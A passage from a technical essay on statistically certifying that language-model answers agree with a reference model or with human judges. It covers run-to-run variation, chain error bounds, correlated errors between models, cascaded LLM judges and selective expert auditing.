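A reference model can make different decisions on the same input, although the notation F(x) implies a single fixed decision. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran a coding model twice on 980 web-development tasks at temperature zero, and 11.5% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. A second copy of the same model would therefore fail a test for 95% consistency, and so would a model that always predicted the reference's more likely outcome. If the reference passes a task with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p),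 and the less likely outcome has a probability of at least half that. At the measured rate, even the best possible predictor would disagree with a new run on at least 5.7% of tasks.

Short decisions vary less, but the variation can still be as large as the effect of compression. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), switching a model to different software without compressing it changed 0.83% of 1,200 decisions, and compressing it to 8 bits changed the same share. A user can measure this background variation by running the reference model twice on the same inputs.

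The 59-question calculation still works when the reference model's answers vary between runs, if both models' settings stay fixed and the user collects one new answer from each model per question. It then bounds how often the two models' new answers differ, including differences caused by the reference model's own variation. To exclude most of that variation, the user can define the reference decision as a majority vote over a fixed number of runs and apply the same rule throughout. If the provider replaces the reference model with a new version, the old certificate does not cover agreement with the new version.

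## How far the two kinds of consistency are alike

A ten-sample vote on Henry's trip serves as a proxy for the answer the model is most likely to give, which no finite number of samples can establish with certainty. A small model serves as a proxy for a reference model that takes too much computation to run on every question. In both cases, the proxy takes less computation, and a user can certify that the two answers match without knowing whether either is correct.

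The test that compares a small model with a reference model can also compare a model's short votes with its long ones. Suppose a user draws 59 questions at random from a source and takes a ten-sample vote and a separate 1,000-sample vote on each, with the larger vote as the reference. If all 59 pairs match, the user can state with 95% confidence that such votes differ on less than 5% of questions from that source. The 1,000-sample vote doesn't always give the model's favoured answer, because even 1,000 samples can't reliably separate two nearly tied answers.

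The user can, however, also certify the favoured answer on a single question. The votes on Henry's problem come from the distribution that defines the favoured answer, so enough of them can certify 25 on that problem alone. A small model's answers come from its own distribution, so sampling it 1,000 times on Henry's problem does not show what the reference model would output. Running the reference model on the problem would show this, but then the user has its answer and no longer needs the small model. Certificates of agreement with a reference model are therefore averages over questions.

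| | Vote and favoured answer | Small model and reference model |
|---|---|---|
| What serves as the reference | The model's most probable answer to the question | The reference model's decision |
| Can the user observe it? | No, samples only give evidence about it | Yes, by running the reference model |
| Data behind the certificate | Repeated answers to the same question | Both models' decisions on a random sample of questions |
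| Scope of the guarantee | One question | An average over questions |
| Errors that perfect agreement reproduces | The model's own systematic errors | The reference model's errors |
| Ways to reduce disagreement | Draw more samples | Improve the small model or give it fewer questions |

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan argue for using the favoured answer as a standard on the grounds that, if someone has to commit to one answer, the favourite is most likely to match a fresh sample from the model. This argument doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

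### Adding up the errors

A user who cares about correctness can join the two kinds of consistency in a chain. For a question drawn at random, let V be the vote, M the model's favoured answer, F the reference model's decision and Y the correct answer. If V = M, M = F and F = Y, the vote is correct. A wrong vote therefore requires at least one of these equalities to fail, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

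P(V ≠ Y) ≤ P(V ≠ M) + P(M ≠ F) + P(F ≠ Y)

If the vote differs from the favoured answer on 1% of questions, the favoured answer differs from the reference model's on 5%, and the reference model is wrong on 6%, the vote is wrong on at most 12%. This bound holds even if the three kinds of failure are not independent.

The vote's error rate reaches 12% only if the failures all fall on different questions. Failures can also cancel out. For example, the favoured answer might differ from the reference model's on 5% of questions because it is right where the reference is wrong. If the vote is also right on the remaining 1%, it makes no errors. The three figures alone are therefore compatible with any error rate from 0% to 12%.

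All three probabilities must refer to the same source of questions. If the reference model is wrong on 6% of school problems but on 30% of competition problems, the bound for competition problems is 36%, even if the other two rates stay the same. If each rate is an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence, their sum is guaranteed to hold with only 85% confidence. To get 95% overall, the user can require about 98.3% for each rate, which raises the number of questions needed in a test with no disagreements from 59 to 80.

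Shorter chains are often better. For example, Li and Long's bound on a vote's average error needs no reference model. A user who has one can leave out the favoured answer and compare the vote with the reference directly, which avoids a term that nobody can observe.

An intermediate step is useful when the number of samples changes. Suppose the user has already compared 200-sample votes with the reference model and now wants to save money by using ten-sample votes. Replacing M with the 200-sample vote makes every term measurable. The user then only has to compare the ten-sample votes with the 200-sample votes, which takes no new calls to the reference model.

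### Questions without a certificate

A per-question certificate such as CITE does not justify the 1% in the chain. If CITE runs with a 1% error limit on every question, it issues a false certificate on at most 1% of questions on average. But the first term of the chain also includes questions on which CITE certifies nothing, where the majority vote may well miss the favoured answer.

Such questions can be common. Ota and colleagues found that, in one test on real answers with a 5% limit, CITE certified the favoured answer in 72% of runs within 64 draws and in 78% within 128. If a 1% limit also left 28% of questions uncertified, the first term could reach 29%, and the bound on the vote's error would rise from 12% to 40%.

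The user could answer only the certified questions, but then all three terms change. If half of the questions get a certificate, in the worst case all the failures in the chain fall in that half, and an error rate of 12% over all questions becomes 24% over the answered ones.

The certificate's error limit is also weaker on this subset, because it does not cap the share of issued certificates that are false. In Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's AIME experiment, the claim may have been false on as many as 101 questions. A 5% limit alone would then allow about five false certificates on average, or about 14% of the 36 that the test issued.

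Certified questions are usually easier, so the error rate among them may be lower than among all questions, but measuring the difference requires checking answers. In Ding's audit, requiring at least 80% agreement lowered GPT-4.1's error rate on GPQA only from 52% to 48%. A sound approach is to run the complete procedure, including its refusals to answer, on a random sample of questions and check the answers it gives.

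### What a reference model can add

More samples cannot expose a model's systematic error, but a reference model can, provided it knows something that the first model doesn't.

Tan and colleagues found evidence that a second model can help detect errors that a model repeats consistently. They trained a small classifier to recognize wrong answers from a model's internal state as it processes the answer. Using the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, which had written the answers, the classifier rated a consistently repeated error as more likely to be wrong than a correct answer 82.5% of the time on science questions. Drawing on a second model raised this to 86.9% with Qwen2.5-72B and 87.9% with Llama3.1-70B. Even Llama3.2-3B, which is less than half the size of Qwen2.5-7B, raised it to 84.5%.

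*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also reports that a weaker second model improves error detection. To save calls, its method uses that model only when the first model's self-consistency is in a middle range.

Other results suggest that reference models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models. A user who picks the most accurate reference model may therefore get one that shares more errors with a good small model.

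*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives even higher figures for forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how much the models share false beliefs, because the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

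Shared errors don't invalidate the chain bound. When the small model and the reference model make the same mistake, the third term, P(F ≠ Y), counts it, even though the second term, P(M ≠ F), does not. The bound covers shared errors only because someone has checked the reference model against correct answers.

### Agreement calibrated against human judges

Agreement within a model can still help to certify agreement with an outside standard. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. Their reference is human preference, by majority where several people judged the same pair. A judge either decides or abstains, and they guarantee

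P(judge agrees with people | judge decides) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. The condition "judge decides" makes this a guarantee about accepted cases, which the per-question certificates could not provide.

The method measures the judge's confidence by prompting the model up to five times. In the full version, each prompt contains five example judgments from one human annotator, a different one each time, so that the model imitates that person's preferences. The average of the probabilities gives the decision and its confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 50% and the judge is likely to abstain.

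The guarantee comes from a separate step. In the main experiments, Jung and colleagues compare the judge's decisions with human preferences on 500 pairs of responses. They then set the confidence threshold by the same strict-to-loose search as in selective answering, with α as the limit on the disagreement rate.

They also arrange three judges in a cascade, from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo, and pass a pair to the next judge when the current one is not confident enough. Each judge has its own threshold and is allotted a third of the failure probability δ. Only one judge decides each pair, so the cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates and cannot exceed the highest of them. The error rates in the chain bound add up instead, because every answer depends on all the links.

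The table shows results on Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two chatbots' responses. The target was 85% agreement with δ = 0.1, and Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
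| GPT-4, threshold set by observed agreement | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold set by confidence limits | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's decisions. The confidence limit matters because a threshold that just met the target on the calibration set missed it on new pairs almost half the time (third row).

Agreement among the simulated annotators contributed less than the method's name suggests. With one prompt instead of five, there is no agreement to measure, yet the cascade still met the target in 90.3% of splits. It decided 60.9% of the pairs, compared with 63.2% with five prompts, at less than a quarter of the cost. In another test, Jung and colleagues gave the example judgments random labels. The average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people was 9.5 percentage points with real labels, 11.3 with random ones and 21.7 without simulated annotators,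 so most of the improvement did not depend on imitating anyone's preferences.

Varying the examples was at least as useful as resampling the model's reasoning. With Mistral-7B as the judge on a set of chatbot responses, simulated annotators ranked a decision that people agreed with above one they disagreed with 63% of the time, compared with 57% for semantic entropy over 20 sampled explanations. On summaries, both methods did so 65% of the time.

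The certificate is limited by the human judgments it uses as a reference. An average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the judges decided, compared with 82% on pairs where the judges abstained, so the judges abstained partly on questions that people also dispute. Even unanimous agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because people can overlook errors. Asked "Who is Nicola Tesla?", one chatbot gave a four-word answer and another gave a full paragraph that called the male inventor "she". Mistral-7B and all the annotators preferred the paragraph, which may be a reasonable preference despite the error.

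Jung and colleagues assume that new pairs resemble the calibration pairs. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption for systems that make decisions one after another. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence is below a moving threshold, plus a small random share of the others. An error found in a random check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents many similar errors in decisions that nobody checked. An error found in a decision below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly. With a target of 10% and random checks on 5% of the confident decisions, the upward step is 170 times as large as the downward one.

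If the expert is always right, the expected share of the system's errors that go unreviewed approaches the target as errors accumulate, regardless of the order or type of questions. For a system that is wrong on 10% of its decisions, a 10% target leaves about 1% of all decisions wrong. The confidence score can be the agreement among repeated samples, and the guarantee holds even if that score is uninformative. Systematic errors with high agreement would pass the threshold, and within the procedure only the random checks can find them.
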